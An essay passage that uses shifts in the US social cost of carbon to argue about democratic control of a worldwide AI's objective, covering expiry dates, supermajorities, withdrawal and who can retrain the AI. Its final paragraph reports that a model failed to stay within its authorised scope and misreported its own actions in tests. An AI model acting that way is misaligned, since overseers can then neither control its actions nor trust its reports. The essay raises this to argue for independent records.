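American agencies have used the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one more tonne of emissions, to judge whether climate rules are worth their cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes how the figure has changed with each new president. In his first term, Donald Trump disbanded the group of agencies that maintained it, and the EPA then counted only damage within the United States. In 2021 Joe Biden restored the group and its worldwide estimates, with an interim figure of $51 a tonne. The EPA raised this to $190 in 2023.

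Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions:

| Year | Price per tonne | Value of the emissions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | $10 million to $80 million |
| 2021 | $51 | $510 million |
| 2023 | $190 | $1.9 billion |
| Since May 2025 | Usually none | No dollar value |

The prices use slightly different base years for inflation and emissions, but the differences are far too small to explain the changes. The rule passes the test only in 2023.

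The $190 estimate is based on a discount rate that starts at 2%. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) takes three starting rates, 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, from evidence on market interest rates and lets them fall over time to reflect uncertainty about future interest rates. It also averages the results of three models of climate damage.

JD Supra, a legal news site, attributes most of the estimate's rise from $51 to the lower discount rate and better science. The Congressional Research Service's figures for emissions in 2030 help separate the two effects. At a 2.5% discount rate, the new method raised the estimate by a little over half, from $89 to $140. Lowering the rate to 1.5% then nearly tripled it, to $380.

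Trump disbanded the group again on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In May his acting regulatory chief, Jeffrey Clark, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that they would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where a law did require it, they were to return to guidance from 2003, which used discount rates of 3% and 7%. They were also to consider only effects within the United States unless they had to look further. He cited uncertainties as his reason, including which discount rate is appropriate and whether human emissions are changing the climate.

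The following month the EPA proposed repealing limits on power plants' carbon emissions. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that the agency's analysis put no price on the climate damage. The agency completed the repeal in September 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026). *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants* (Sorg, 2026) reports that 21 states had sued by 2 October.

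### Did voters correct a number or pass on a bill?

On one reading, American voters corrected a value parameter when they elected Trump, who had openly opposed climate regulation. Biden had also changed the figure by executive order, without a vote in Congress, so his opponents could fairly say they used the same method. Tucker points out that the EPA isn't independent of the president, which gives its decisions some democratic legitimacy.

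There is also a serious argument for a higher discount rate. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, notes in *Social Cost of Carbon* that American shares have returned about 7% a year over two centuries. It uses this return to make Nordhaus's investment argument, which still depends on somebody making the investment and passing on the proceeds.

But the argument supports lowering the price per tonne, whereas Clark mostly abolished it. Uncertainty is a reason to give a range. The EPA warned in its 2023 report that damage left out of the estimate is implicitly valued at zero, so leaving out all damage values all of it at zero. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped establish the federal figure and so has a stake in it, told Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. The election is also weak evidence about the discount rate, since people were also voting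 on immigration, prices and much else.

On the other reading, one electorate shifted costs onto people without a vote. This reading is most convincing for the instruction to count only domestic effects, under which a flood that does $1 million of damage in Bangladesh counts for nothing at any discount rate. The same damage in Louisiana a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at a constant 2% rate and $1,150 at 7%, and the victims are Americans who haven't been born.

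Defenders of domestic figures say that a government answers to its own citizens and that other countries may not reciprocate. The Congressional Research Service also gives the reply that damage abroad can hurt Americans and that American cuts may encourage other countries to make their own. In both arguments, foreigners' losses matter only because of their effects on Americans. Bangladeshis had no vote in 2021 either. That year's change happened to favour them, but their protection depended on an American election.

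The first reading seems right about how Americans value their own money, and the second about everyone else's losses. This suggests that no group should be able to lower, on its own, the weight a worldwide AI gives to other people's losses. Anyone who removes a value parameter should also have to publish what replaces it, and small changes need the same publicity as large ones. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that in September 2025 the EPA replaced a 2% discount rate with 3% and 7% for a separate air-pollution tool by editing a page of questions and answers.

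A correction made by one electorate can also limit what the next one can change. Harvard's Salata Institute warns, ECNS reports, that if the EPA wins the lawsuits over the endangerment finding, the ruling could permanently bar later administrations from regulating greenhouse gases from transport. Congress could still pass a new law, but that is much harder than issuing a new order.

### Expiry dates, supermajorities and withdrawal

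An expiry date on the AI's mandate would make people reconsider its objective even if nobody had enough power to force an amendment. If the mandate ended after ten years, those who wanted to keep it would have to win support again, including from voters who were children when it began.

If the AI's objective expires unless states renew it, a few states could let it lapse. Suppose renewal needs the consent of all 200 states. If each is 99.5% likely to agree, independently of the rest, the chance that they all agree is only about 37%. Any state could also demand favours in return for its consent, and a steelmaker would put off buying a furnace as the expiry date approached. A lapse would be most dangerous if the AI controlled solar geoengineering, because a sudden stop would bring rapid warming. It would be safer to keep the last limits in force for a few years after the objective expires,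 and to renew by a large majority instead of by consensus.

Supermajorities make commitments last longer, but they favour whatever came first, as the two-thirds rule for cooling did. A high threshold is easier to defend for a right, such as the right to a habitable homeland, than for a number taken from a disputed forecast. The threshold can also apply to states and people separately. Many EU laws need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A similar rule for amending the AI's objective would prevent either a few giant countries or a hundred tiny ones from changing it alone.

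Lazar's argument strongly supports a right to withdraw, since an authorisation that people can't take back soon stops being theirs. The UN climate convention lets a state leave on a year's notice, and ECNS reports that the United States has withdrawn from it. But a state that left an AI's jurisdiction would still share the atmosphere with every other state. A large emitter that left would save the whole cost of its cuts and, like the bloc that switched to a laxer system, pass most of the extra damage on to others, while Tuvalu would gain nothing by leaving.

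Forbidding withdrawal would mean coercing people who had taken back their consent, which is hard to justify. One compromise is to let a state leave the AI system but keep its obligations to other countries. The state could choose its own methods and software, while a separate treaty would still limit its emissions and require it to pay any compensation it already owed. Someone would still have to enforce that treaty against a large emitter, which no court can do today.

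These legal powers would also require the technical means to use them. If only one company could retrain the AI, a vote to amend the objective would take effect only if that company agreed to carry it out. States would need their own copies of the software, staff who could run it, and a simpler fallback system for the months when the AI was switched off.

A mandate limits an AI system only if the system keeps to it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model also failed in some tests to report accurately what it had done. Anyone hearing an appeal against an AI's decision would therefore need records that the AI had not written itself.
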